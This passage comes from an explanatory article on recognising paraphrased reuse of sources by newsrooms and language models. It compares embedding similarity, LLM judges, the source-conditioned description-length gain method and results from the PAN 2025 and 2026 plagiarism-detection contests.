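These four models are small or older, and a one-sentence report is very different from a newspaper article. Still, the experiment shows how close paraphrase could do harm without anyone intending it. If one model rewords a press release for ten websites, another model that reads those websites may treat them as ten independent sources.

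### Fifteen agencies and one newsroom

The Slovenian Press Agency has few correspondents abroad, so its journalists write foreign news from other agencies' reports, received under exchange agreements. *Rewrite the News* (Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,037 of the agency's English articles, from about four weeks in autumn 2023 and February 2025, with 237,551 reports from 15 foreign agencies in seven languages.

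They turned each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, using a model that gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings in different languages. They counted any two sentences from the same day with a cosine similarity above 0.6 as a match, which produced 8,432 pairs. They discarded the pairs in which the Slovenian article was older than the foreign report, which left 4,004. They then kept only the earliest foreign match for each Slovenian sentence, assuming it was the most likely source, which left 1,087 pairs.

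Kuntur and colleagues put the share of Slovenian articles with reused material at 52%, but by their own count only 387 articles (37%) still had a match after the time filter, and 37% is the safer figure. The reuse was mostly reworded. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other, and the rest involved several sentences on one side or both. They take this as a sign of summarising and of merging several reports. Some of these matches may instead come from agency templates, because they also found that the most heavily matched sentences followed templates that agencies reuse for similar events.

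The threshold of 0.6 came from about 1,100 pairs of reused passages from Wikipedia, some of them machine-translated. Sentences in matching positions scored between 0.59 and 0.69 on average, depending on the language, while other sentences scored about 0.36. A cut-off so close to the average for reused sentences will miss many of them. It also accepts sentences that only resemble each other. In a second test collection, passages that annotators labelled as failed paraphrases averaged 0.78, while true paraphrases averaged 0.81. In one failed paraphrase, "I can easily believe it" had become "That I can not believe."

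In more than half of the original 8,432 pairs, the Slovenian article came first, so it could not have used the foreign report. These pairs were discarded. The embeddings had matched two agencies' coverage of the same event. The same must be true of some pairs in which the foreign report came first, but the method cannot identify them.

### Two articles, one release

As the first section noted, if the *Eastmere Gazette* and a local radio station each reword the council's note, their articles will be similar even though neither used the other's. This is the shared-origin problem, and it affects every method that compares texts in pairs.

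*An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (Horne and Adalı, 2018) linked near-identical articles from 92 news sites and treated the later article in each pair as the copy. This method can produce false links when several sites share a source. If five sites reprint an Associated Press story one after another, the six texts form 15 pairs and the method links them all, but only the five links between a site and the agency are right. Publication dates can also mislead. Infowars, a conspiracy site, published a writer's articles about a fund opposing Donald Trump days before Fox News carried identical text. The method would conclude that Fox copied Infowars, but the writer may have supplied both.

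The Cardiff researchers found longer chains. Of the 259 stories that seemed to come entirely from publicity, 47% closely matched agency copy, which suggests that the agency had reworked the release and the newspaper had then reworked the agency's version. *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, the full report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues, also describes journalists who used both the release and the agency's version, and others who ignored the agency and used the release directly. With any of these routes, the release, the agency report and the newspaper story can closely resemble one another.

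Details missing from the release help to tell the routes apart. If the *Gazette* and the radio station share only what is in the council's note, the note is enough to explain the resemblance. If both say that the work will last twelve weeks, when the council said eleven, one probably used the other, or both used a third text containing the mistake. Metales and colleagues recommend looking for shared errors, along with agency credits, the ownership of outlets and the timing of publication. But an investigator who has never seen the council's note cannot tell which details were added later, and will probably mistake the earliest surviving article for the origin.

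### From newspapers to model outputs

Publication dates can help rule out sources for a language model's output, as they do for news stories, but they narrow the search less. *NewsDeps* (Hamborg, Meschenmoser and colleagues, 2019) compared each news article only with earlier ones, since information cannot flow backwards in time. A model likewise cannot have used a page that appeared after it fetched its sources or, if it had no search tool, after its training data ended. Checking dates leaves a day or two of candidates for a news story, but everything published before the cut-off for a model writing from its training data.

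Choosing the earliest match as the source is also riskier with a model. The Slovenian newsroom had a record of when each foreign report arrived, similar to a search tool's log. Without such a log, the earliest match is only a guess at where the information began, and the model may have read a later rewrite instead. Still, a reader who wants to know whose account an answer repeats may care more about the origin than about which version the model read.

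In METER, shared quotations were hard to interpret because a reporter at a trial can quote the same words as the agency without using its copy. This difficulty nearly disappears with chatbots, which normally can't hear a speaker directly, so a genuine quotation in a chatbot's answer came from some document and a false one is the model's invention. A shared quotation is therefore good evidence that the model used a written source, but it doesn't do much to identify which one, because every article built on a release tends to carry the same quotation.

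Metales and colleagues measured what share of the names, numbers, dates and quotations in a later report were absent from an earlier one, and flagged the later report as a copy when the share was below 0.4. The test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. Its accuracy came from the names and figures, and quotations added nothing. The test flagged only 17% of 63 pairs of articles that outlets had drawn from a common source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. When the researchers told phi4 to invent a few extra details, the share of its reworded articles that the test caught fell to 74%.

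The test looks for exact matches, and the researchers had told their models to keep every name and number. A writer who blurs the details can escape it. The close paraphrase of the Eastmere note turns "eleven weeks" into "about two and a half months", "3 March" into "early March", and four supports out of six into "two thirds". By a hand count, five of its eight names, dates and figures have no exact match in the council's note, a share of 0.63, so the test would classify it as independent reporting.

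## How can reuse be recognised when the words have changed?

Tests that look for exact matches miss the close paraphrase of the Eastmere note, but anyone who reads the two texts side by side can see that one rewords the other. Software can approximate that judgement by comparing the meanings of sentences, asking a language model to compare the two texts, or measuring how much easier the output is for a model to predict when it is given the source.

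### Comparing sentences by meaning

An embedding of a sentence, like those that linked Slovenian articles to foreign ones, is a list of several hundred numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction. For lists u and v it is

cosine(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) / (|u| × |v|)

where |u| is the square root of the sum of u's squared entries. With only two numbers per sentence, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0.

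Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, describe one contest team that made each sentence's embedding by averaging ready-made lists of numbers, one for each word. Averaging ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get identical embeddings. Most teams instead used neural networks that process the whole sentence, so word order can affect the result.

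Su, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Generative Plagiarism Detection Method*, set out a complete procedure of this kind:

1. Split both documents into sentences and record where each sentence starts.
2. Compute two embeddings for every sentence, one with a network called Sentence-BERT and one with a network called MPNet, plus a list of TF-IDF weights.
3. For each sentence of the output, find the five most similar sentences in the source by each measure.
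4. Accept a pair if its Sentence-BERT similarity exceeds 0.35, its MPNet similarity exceeds 0.50 or its TF-IDF similarity exceeds 0.55. If all three fall short, pass the pair to a trained classifier that reads the two sentences together.
5. Join neighbouring matches into a block if they come in the same order in both documents and lie no more than five sentences apart. Discard blocks with fewer than two matches.

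On the Eastmere texts, each of the paraphrase's three sentences should match the corresponding sentence of the council's note. These matches are in order, so they form one block that covers the whole paraphrase. Only the synthesis's opening sentence clearly matches a sentence in the note, and a single match is too short to make a block. The merging rules would therefore rank the paraphrase as closer to the note than the synthesis, which n-gram containment did not. This assumes that the synthesis's sentence about bus route 7 does not match the council's sentence about buses, and with a threshold as low as 0.35 it might.

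Su and colleagues reached a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.58 on a sample of the contest's training data. They report that the system does well on obvious copying but is still limited on complex rewrites.

### Where to draw the line

A cosine similarity of 0.65 has no fixed meaning, because each network spreads its scores differently. The organisers of the 2025 contest tested three networks, using each to pair every paragraph of the suspicious document with the most similar paragraph in the source, and kept the pairs above a cut-off. Guo and colleagues list the best cut-offs as 0.596, 0.697 and 0.727, so a pair scoring 0.65 would count as reuse with one network but not with the other two.

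To set each cut-off, the organisers tried 100 evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. They chose the value with the highest sum of the share of reused paragraph pairs scoring above it and the share of pairs without reuse scoring below it. This rule weights the two shares equally however rare reuse is, so precision will be low where reuse is rare.

Passage length matters too, because an embedding of a whole page blends all its subjects, and a single reworded sentence hardly changes it. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* that the winning team tried search units from single sentences to whole documents, and single sentences worked best. The team also combined embeddings with BM25 so that rare words still counted.

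Embeddings are weak where a small change of wording makes a large difference in meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* gives the example of deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do", which reverses the meaning. It also pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which mean much the same but share no words. A good embedding should place that pair close together, but it may also do so for the sentences with and without "not", because they are about the same thing and differ by one word.

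Numbers raise the same difficulty. A sentence about the bridge closing for eleven weeks and one about it closing for twelve will have nearly the same embedding, although the difference could show which of two documents a model used. The organisers of the 2026 contest therefore added a simple baseline that matches only numbers, as they had noticed that language models rarely change them when paraphrasing.

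### Asking a language model to judge

Another approach is to give both texts to a language model and ask whether one reuses the other. *PlagBench* (Lee, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is a large test of this, built from human-written abstracts of scientific papers, five-sentence stories and items from a technology newsletter. Three models, Llama 2 (70B), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, wrote a paraphrase, a short summary and a non-plagiarised text for each source they received. This produced 46,500 pairs, 15,500 of each kind. Verbatim copies needed no model.

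To produce the innocent texts, the researchers gave the model the first two sentences of the source and two of its keywords, and asked it to write its own continuation. Each innocent text therefore shares the source's subject but has different details. Such texts are harder to tell from paraphrases than unrelated documents are, but easier than two reporters' accounts of the same event, which agree on many details.

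Lee and colleagues then checked the quality of the pairs, first with automatic scores and then by having three people annotate each pair in a sample. All three annotators agreed on 52% of their labels for paraphrases, 75% for summaries and 87% for innocent texts. Disagreement was most common when a paraphrase shared few words with its source and used more complex language. The researchers discarded the disputed cases, leaving 545 of roughly 1,200 paraphrases. Many of the discarded paraphrases must have been the heavily reworded ones that ordinary software misses, so the remaining test is easier than detecting paraphrase in real use.

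The final test had 810 pairs. In its harder version, the judge received definitions of verbatim copying, paraphrase and summary, reasoned step by step, and chose one of those labels or "no plagiarism". The table shows the results for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five models tested, as counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 135 | 134 |
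| Paraphrase | 135 | 127 |
| Summary | 135 | 22 |
| Innocent | 405 | 366 |

All eight paraphrases that GPT-4 Turbo mislabelled were by Llama 2, whose paraphrases were also the least faithful to their sources. The models scored low on summaries mostly because they labelled short ones as paraphrases, so they still recognised the reuse. But a close paraphrase keeps the detail that a summary drops, so a judge that labels most summaries as paraphrases cannot show that an output is a *close* paraphrase.

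GPT-4 Turbo's overall accuracy was 80.1%, slightly below the 82.3% of an older specialised detector based on semantic similarity and text alignment. The comparison favours the older detector, which only had to answer yes or no and got credit for any summary it flagged. It also wrongly flagged about a fifth of the legitimate texts, twice as many as GPT-4 Turbo. On the yes-or-no question, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 (70B) were nearly perfect when the prompt included worked examples or asked for reasoning. With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 did little better than guessing, and Llama 2 often gave no answer.

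Two commercial plagiarism checkers did much worse on paraphrase. GPTZero's checker never flagged a text that wasn't plagiarised, but it caught only 37% of the verbatim copies and almost none of the paraphrases. Lee and colleagues suggest that such tools either fail to find the source online or rely on matching strings.

GPT-4 Turbo dates from late 2023, and current models would probably score higher. It is hard to say how much higher, partly because people are an unreliable benchmark. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* summarises experiments in which people were right 55.7% of the time on plagiarism cases made from scientific papers, while models trained on different types of paraphrase were right 66.5% of the time. On cases made from Wikipedia, people were right 78.4% of the time and the models 89.6%.

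Prompt design can also make a judge more reliable. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes a way to test outputs against EU copyright law, draws three features from earlier research on legal questions. The prompt should contain the actual definitions, break the question into smaller ones, and allow only fixed verdicts with reasons. For an Eastmere output, the smaller questions might be which of the council's facts appear, whether they come in the council's order, and whether any fact comes from elsewhere. These questions would separate the close paraphrase from the synthesis better than a single question about plagiarism.

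Guo and colleagues object that a judge's decision can still depend on the wording of the prompt and does not give a stable measure of how much each source contributed. Their method produces such a measure.

### How much easier the source makes the output to predict

A language model processes a text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. The less probable the actual next token is, the more surprising it is. Information theory measures this surprise as the length of an ideal code, which uses −log p units to record a token that had probability p. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

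Let P be the output and S a candidate source. The *description length* of P is the total over all its tokens, where pₜ is the token at position t:

L⁰(P) = −Σ log p(pₜ | earlier tokens of P)

Now place S in front of P and let the same model score exactly the same tokens again:

Lˢ(P) = −Σ log p(pₜ | S, earlier tokens of P)

Subtracting the second length from the first gives the saving due to the source:

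D(P ← S) = L⁰(P) − Lˢ(P) = log p(P | S) − log p(P)

This is the description-length gain, and Guo and colleagues call their method *source-conditioned description-length gain*, or SCDG. Subtracting the baseline removes what the model could predict without the source. A stock phrase such as "the local authority says" has a short description with or without the council's note, so it adds little to D.

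Because each length is a sum over tokens, D is also a sum, with one gain per token:

gₜ = log p(pₜ | S, earlier tokens) − log p(pₜ | earlier tokens)

If the note raises a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.40, the token becomes 20 times as likely and its gain is log 20, or 3.0 nats. Recording the token takes 5.6 bits without the note and 1.3 bits with it. Four tokens of the Eastmere paraphrase might score as follows, with invented probabilities.

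| Token | Without the note | With the note | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Quay", after "Buses will use" | 0.001 | 0.60 | 6.4 |
| "corrosion", where the note has "rust" | 0.02 | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| "the", before "cost" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "about", where the note has "eleven weeks" | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.7 |

The gain for "corrosion" shows how the method can detect reuse after rewording. The word does not appear in the note, but a model that has just processed a sentence about rust in a bridge gives a higher probability to words with the same meaning. The method needs no list of synonyms or training on examples of plagiarism, because the language model learned such connections during its original training. Gains can also be negative, as for "about", where the output departs from the wording that the source made likely. Guo and colleagues include the negative gains in the total.

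Guo and colleagues average the gains so that an output does not score higher just because it is longer. Suppose an output has 100 tokens, of which ten gain 3.0 nats and the rest gain nothing. The mean gain is 0.3 nats, but the mean over the 10% of tokens with the largest gains is 3.0 nats, so a short reworded passage stands out even in a long output. The researchers call this second average *top-q*, where q is the percentage of tokens included.

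The mean gain and the top-tenth average are more informative together than either is alone. If every token in an output gains 0.3 nats, both averages are 0.3, but if the same mean comes from a few large gains, the top-tenth average is much higher. A small gain spread over the whole text could come from a shared subject or style, while a few large gains are more likely to mark particular facts that the output took from the source.

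### Why the score has a direction

The gain from S to P generally differs from the gain from P to S, because the method scores the tokens of one text with the other as context, and swapping the texts changes both the tokens scored and the context. Guo and colleagues present this asymmetry as an advantage over cosine similarity, which is the same in either direction.

The direction with the higher score does not show who copied whom. If a model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, Bayes' rule would make the total gain in log-probability the same both ways, since log p(P | S) − log p(P) would equal log p(S | P) − log p(S). Real models are not perfectly consistent, so the totals differ somewhat, but most of the difference between the scores should come from dividing by the length of the predicted text. If a 50-token answer and a 500-token web page each gain 60 nats when predicted from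 the other, the answer's mean gain is 1.2 nats per token and the page's is 0.12.

Containment has a direction for the same reason. Working out which text came first still requires dates or other outside evidence.

### Taking the source away piece by piece

A high gain could arise because any text on the same subject helps the model, or because a longer context does. Guo and colleagues tested whether the gain comes from the reused material itself. They took 300 pairs of documents from the 2025 contest, in which a language model had reworded passages from one scientific paper and placed them in another. For each pair, they cut the original version of one reworded passage into eight chunks and kept none, two, four, six or all eight. They replaced the missing chunks with news text of the same length to keep the contexts about equally long. Repeating this five times with different random choices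 gave 7,500 contexts. They scored each context with three language models of about eight billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3.

The gain on reworded text rose steadily as more of the original's eight chunks were restored. From no chunks to all eight, the fitted increase was 0.163 to 0.170 nats per token, depending on the model. On text that did not come from the source, it was 0.011 to 0.018.

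An increase of 0.16 nats makes the average token about 17% more likely. This figure probably understates the effect, because the reworded text also included passages from other parts of the source, whose originals were not in the context. The chunks were in random order even when all eight were present, so the gain does not depend on the source's original order.

The conclusion is limited because the replacement text came from news stories, which have little to do with physics or computer science. The experiment therefore compares the right paragraphs of a scientific paper with irrelevant material. A second paper on the same subject would have been a more demanding replacement and might have raised the gain on both kinds of text. Guo and colleagues examined shared subject matter separately, using pairs of news stories about the same event.

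### The test on 6,791 pairs

To compare SCDG with other methods, Guo and colleagues used 6,791 pairs of scientific documents from the same contest. In 4,777 pairs, one document contained reworded text from the other, and the remaining 2,014 pairs had no such reuse. They split the pairs into training and test portions in 20 ways, never letting a document appear in both, and set SCDG's threshold on the training portion each time. The table gives the median results on the test portions, with a row added for a detector that flags every pair.

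| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every pair | 0.703 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.825 |
| Small language model as judge | 0.703 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.826 |
| BM25 | 0.748 | 0.954 | 0.759 | 0.837 |
| Embeddings | 0.773 | 0.950 | 0.660 | 0.852 |
| N-gram overlap | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.386 | 0.904 |
| SCDG (Llama 3.1, mean gain) | 0.918 | 0.970 | 0.204 | 0.943 |

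The F1 scores are all high because about 70% of the pairs are real cases of reuse. Flagging every pair would score 0.825, so the embeddings' 0.852 is barely better than using no detector. The false positive rate separates the methods much more clearly. Of the 404 pairs without reuse in each test portion, SCDG wrongly flagged about 82, n-gram overlap about 156 and embeddings about 267. SCDG did best, but a false positive rate of one in five is still too high for routine screening. If one pair in ten were a real case, the mix at which n-gram overlap had a precision of 22%, SCDG's precision would be about 35%.

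Embeddings had two disadvantages in this test. Greiner-Petter and colleagues had built the 2025 data by pairing each paper with the paper whose embedding was closest to its own, so even the innocent pairs have similar embeddings. Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings over whole documents but kept a threshold that the contest organisers had chosen for single paragraphs. A better threshold would help only partly, because embeddings also do worse on a measure that uses no threshold. A randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent pair 79% of the time with embeddings, 85% with n-gram overlap and 94% with SCDG.

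N-gram overlap works well on reworded text here because a detector only has to decide whether a pair of long documents contains any reuse, and a few surviving phrases are enough. The contest instead asked for every reworded passage, and its own n-gram baseline found few of them. Greiner-Petter and colleagues also noticed that language models often left technical passages, especially those with formulas, close to the original.

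Some of the false positives may be real reuse that the labels miss. Citron and Ginsparg found that authors often recycle their own text, and a paper's closest neighbour on arXiv is sometimes another paper by the same authors. The contest's labels record only the text that a language model inserted, so a method that flagged passages recycled before the contest would be marked wrong. Such labelling errors would affect every method in the table, and nobody has counted them.

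The judge in this test was Llama 3 with eight billion parameters, a much smaller model than GPT-4 Turbo. It called nearly every pair plagiarism under all four prompts that Guo and colleagues tried. When two documents were too long, the researchers also removed the middle of each before giving them to the judge. The result is a reason to be cautious about using small models to judge long papers, but it is weak evidence of how well a large current model would judge the complete texts.

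Mean gain and top-q gave almost the same F1 with Llama 3.1, 0.943 and 0.945, probably because the reworded passages usually made up a large part of the document. In the contest data, they replaced between 20% and 100% of its paragraphs. Top-q should help more when a model takes one paragraph from a source and writes the rest from other material, but this test has few such cases.

The mean gain's lead over simple word matching also depends on the threshold. When Guo and colleagues chose thresholds on a mixture of these documents and same-event news pairs, its F1 fell to 0.894, just below the 0.900 scored by counting shared four-word sequences. The organisers concede in *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) that the 2025 data lacked realism, because they had inserted the plagiarism paragraph by paragraph into otherwise genuine papers.

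### What the gain depends on

Like the other scores, the gain cannot prove that an output came from a source, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Two independent rewordings of the council's note would each make the other easier to predict.

The score also depends on the model that computes it. If that model saw the source many times in training, it might predict the output well without being given the source, and adding the source would then improve the prediction only slightly. A paraphrase of a famous speech could therefore score lower than an equally close paraphrase of the Eastmere note. The scientific papers in the test come from arXiv, which developers commonly include in training data, so this effect may already have lowered some of the reported gains. If an output comes from a model that memorized its source, an investigator would do better to score it with an older model that could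 not have seen the source.

The computation SCDG needs limits where it is practical, because it has to run a language model over the source and the output together for every candidate. With embeddings, a search engine can process a million web pages once, store the results and quickly compare every new output with all of them. The SCDG test on document pairs used eight high-end graphics processors, and the search test scored only a shortlist of 1,000 candidates per document. Someone with a log of the five pages that a chatbot fetched could easily run SCDG on them, but running it on the whole web would be infeasible.

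The candidate source and the output must also fit into the model's context together. For the test on pairs, the researchers excluded any pair longer than 128,000 tokens. For the search test, they used a context of 32,768 tokens and shortened sources that were too long to the parts that shared the most words with the output. This could discard the passage that the output had reworded most thoroughly.

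Each token has its own gain, but Guo and colleagues have not tested whether highlighting the tokens with the largest gains correctly locates the copied passages, and they warn against treating such highlights as verified. To show an editor which paragraph of an answer came from the council's note, someone can use sentence alignment, which lists matching passages that the editor can read and check.

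## How well do detectors work when a language model has done the rewording?

Most people who check a text for reuse use a commercial text-matching service, which compares it with a large index of web pages, papers and student work. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021), Jan Philip Wahle and colleagues tested two of these services: Turnitin, which had the largest market share, and PlagScan, one of the best performers in an earlier independent comparison. They submitted passages of one to ten sentences from Wikipedia, arXiv papers and student theses, some unaltered and others reworded by SpinBot or SpinnerChief, which mostly swap words for synonyms. These tools are cruder than language models. For example, SpinBot turned an approach "based on operator algebras" into one "dependent on administrator algebras".

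The table gives the average share of the text that each service reported as matching. Each average comes from only ten or twenty documents, so it is rough.

| Version of the text | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, arXiv | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7% | 84.0% | 65.0% | 44.6% |
| SpinnerChief, about 13% of words changed | 74.5% | 58.5% | 19.1% | 9.2% |
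| SpinnerChief, about 19% of words changed | 50.1% | 38.8% | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| SpinBot, a similar share changed | 30.2% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Exact matching would produce roughly this kind of drop. If a tool changes a fifth of the words at random, a run of five words survives intact about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and a run of eight about a sixth.

Detection failed on the theses for another reason. Turnitin matched only 5.4% of the unaltered thesis passages, probably because its index held few of those theses. With the other texts, the services usually still named the right source. But a low match percentage often falls below the service's warning threshold, so an editor may never open the report.

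In *How Large Language Models are Transforming Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) tested rewording by GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. They had it write several versions of each passage and kept one that stayed close in meaning but shared few words with the original. They counted a text as detected if PlagScan matched more than half of it, and by this measure PlagScan did no better than random guessing.

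That result is weaker evidence than it looks. The task was to separate paraphrased passages from untouched ones, and an untouched Wikipedia passage matches its own page, so a matcher that works as intended could easily flag the untouched passages instead. Human participants given the same task were right 82% of the time about SpinnerChief's text and 53% of the time about GPT-3's, where guessing gives 50%. They never saw an original beside its paraphrase, so the 53% shows only that GPT-3's rewording reads like ordinary writing. People holding both texts might still see the connection.

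Both studies predate ChatGPT, and the services may have improved since, but the 2024 PlagBench tests found the same weakness in two commercial checkers. The PAN contests show more clearly how well current methods work, because their organisers know which paper each reworded passage came from.

### The 2025 contest, with the source in hand

In the 2025 contest, each entrant's software received two papers and had to find the passages in one that a language model had reworded from the other. Greiner-Petter and colleagues built the data in three steps:

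1. They drew 100,000 papers from arXiv, spread evenly over its subject categories, to serve as sources. They matched each with the paper whose embedding was most similar.
2. In the second paper of each pair, they picked a random share of the paragraphs to replace. For each one they looked for the most similar paragraph in the source, giving a weight of 50% to similarity of meaning, 40% to shared rare words and 10% to the section titles.
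3. A language model reworded the source paragraph, and the organisers put the result in place of the original paragraph.

Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion and Mistral with 7 billion generated the reworded text. The finished collection has 78,038 pairs, of which 54,173 contain reuse. Only 7,866 of these remain from Mistral, possibly because it often added explanations, invented facts or got stuck repeating itself.

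Another 4,926 pairs are untouched papers. In the remaining 18,939 pairs, which the organisers call *altered*, a model reworded some of the second paper's own paragraphs without using the source. A detector that only detects machine-written prose will flag these paragraphs and lose precision.

The models received one of three prompts for each paragraph:

- The *simple* prompt (60% of paragraphs) told the model to paraphrase the paragraph "for a professional audience".
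- The *default* prompt (30%) told it to change the sentence structure and the wording, bring in general knowledge and keep the overlap as small as possible.
- The *complex* prompt (10%) told it to rephrase the paragraph completely. It also included the preceding paragraph, so that the new text would fit its surroundings.

### How plagdet scores a detector

A system had to mark each reused passage and the place in the source that it came from, as PAN's *Generative Plagiarism Detection* sets out. The scoring counts characters. Recall is the share of reused characters that the system marked, and precision is the share of marked characters that really were reused. *Granularity* is the average number of separate pieces in which the system reported each passage it found, so 1 is ideal. The main score, *plagdet*, combines all three:

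plagdet = F1 / log₂(1 + granularity)

Suppose a system marks 1,000 characters, and 800 of them fall within a reused passage of 1,000 characters. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. If the system reports the passage as one piece, plagdet divides F1 by log₂ 2, or 1, and the score is 0.8. If it reports three pieces, plagdet divides F1 by log₂ 4, or 2, and the score falls to 0.4. The penalty makes sense for an editor who would rather read one finding than three fragments of it.

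The table shows the results on the 2025 data and on the data from PAN's 2012 contest, which predates language models that can paraphrase.

| System | 2025 recall | 2025 precision | 2025 plagdet | 2012 recall | 2012 precision | 2012 plagdet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linq embeddings, by paragraph | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Team Yukino, averaged word embeddings | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | not run | not run | not run |
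| Foshan University, sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Su and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2 embeddings, by paragraph | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama embeddings, by paragraph | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Luo and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Exact matching, the 2012 baseline | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.29 |

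### What the 2025 results show

Linq-Embed-Mistral, an embedding model built for text retrieval, did best. The organisers added it after the contest, when they saw that every entrant compared sentences by a similarity score. Linq found 82% of the reused text, but 42% of the text it marked had not been reused.

Exact matching found 8%. Its precision was also poor for a method that reports only identical text (0.59, compared with 0.99 on the older data), probably because closely related papers share stock phrases and recycled text.

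Nearly every system found the most reuse when the model received the simple prompt and the least when it received the complex one. Mistral's rewording was the easiest to detect. Llama's embeddings, however, did worse on text that Llama had reworded. A detector of AI writing often does best on text from its own model because it examines how probable each word is. Comparing embeddings doesn't use those probabilities, so it lacks this advantage.

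The altered paragraphs showed which systems wrongly flag text as plagiarised. The entrants' systems all flagged them less often than real reuse, in some cases by 20 percentage points. The Qwen2 and Llama embeddings flagged them more often than real reuse, about twice as often in Llama's case. The organisers suggest that these embeddings cannot distinguish reuse from shared subject matter because the two papers are already so similar in subject.

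Most entrants in PAN's 2014 contest scored above 0.8 on plagdet, while most systems in 2025 scored below 0.6. Greiner-Petter and colleagues could not tell whether the task had become harder or the entries simpler.

### Why exact matching won on the older data

Exact matching scored 0.29 on the 2012 data and Linq scored 0.17, mostly because of granularity. Linq reported each passage in eight pieces on average, and exact matching in 2.4. Before the division for granularity, Linq's F1 was about 0.55 against 0.52 for exact matching, and it found more of the reused text. Reuse in the earlier contests could be as short as part of a sentence, and the organisers concede that they should not have applied their paragraph-based method to it.

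The entrants' failure is more worrying. Recall fell from 0.57 to 0.03 for Foshan University's system and from 0.38 to 0.01 for the system by Su and colleagues. Both teams had set their cut-offs on pairs of arXiv papers reworded by the same three models, and these cut-offs did not carry over to other material. Neither did exact matching. A score on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector would do on a chatbot's answer about a bridge closure.

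### A related pair needs only a few shared phrases

N-gram overlap did far better than this in the test on pairs, where a detector only had to decide whether two papers were connected at all, which requires little evidence. For a method that counts shared four-word runs, the best cut-off Guo and colleagues used was 4.2%. A pair counted as reuse if at least that share of the suspicious paper's words lay in four-word runs that also occur in the source. In a paper of 6,000 words, that is about 250 words. If a model reworded half the paper, the pair would reach the cut-off with only one in twelve of the reworded words in such runs, in any paragraph.

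The method cannot measure how closely a text follows its source, though. In the close paraphrase of the Eastmere note, four of the 48 words (8%) are in a shared run, "Quay Road, and the". For the synthesis the figure is about 11%, because of "on 3 March for eleven weeks". Both pass the cut-off, so the method would correctly connect both texts to the council's note. It would again rank the synthesis higher, because a single shared phrase decides the result in texts this short.

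### The 2026 contest, with the sources unknown

For 2026 the organisers stopped giving systems the source. They reasoned in *Overview of PAN 2026* that the exact boundaries of a reused passage mean less once a model has reworded it thoroughly. Systems had to search about 100,000 scientific papers for the two to four that a model had used to write a new one.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues began with 1,000 sets of four related arXiv papers, leaving out near-duplicates. They gave 250 sets to each of four models: GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion, and two models with 8 billion, Llama 3.1 and a version of DeepSeek-R1. When a model had to merge several papers directly, it tended to write something like a survey, so the organisers divided the work into stages:

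1. The model merged the abstracts of the first two papers.
2. It cut the merged abstract to about a third of its length. The prompt told it not to make the text sound like a combination of several works.
3. It wrote a full paper from the short abstract and the two sources, with instructions to paraphrase and not to invent results.
4. If there was a third source, the model merged the generated paper with it in the same way, and then did the same with a fourth.

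By the end of a chain of four, the model had rewritten material from the first two papers three times and material from the last paper once. The organisers therefore graded the sources by importance, giving the last source grade 3, the third grade 2 and the first two grade 1.

Of the 1,000 attempts, 898 produced a usable text. The organisers discarded about 30% of these because of their length. Two language models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the rest out of ten, and GPT-5.4 used the scores to choose 50 texts from each generating model. Of the final 200 texts, 32 have two sources, 122 have three and 46 have four.

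The scoring guide for this filtering gave points for concrete clues that would help someone find the sources and marked down texts that were nearly unrecoverable. The contest therefore measures how well systems find sources when traces have survived, but not how often rewording removes those traces. The guide also gave no points for "multi-source visibility" to a text that "mostly looks like one dominant source", so a close paraphrase of a single paper, with a few sentences from others, would have lost marks at this stage.

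The original plan also included authentic papers with no source in the collection, so that a system would sometimes have to answer "none". In the final set, every text has at least two sources, so the 2026 results contain no false positive rate.

### How nDCG grades a ranked list

A search system returns a list with its best guess first. The contest's main measure, *normalised discounted cumulative gain*, or nDCG, gives credit for true sources near the top of the list. For the first ten places:

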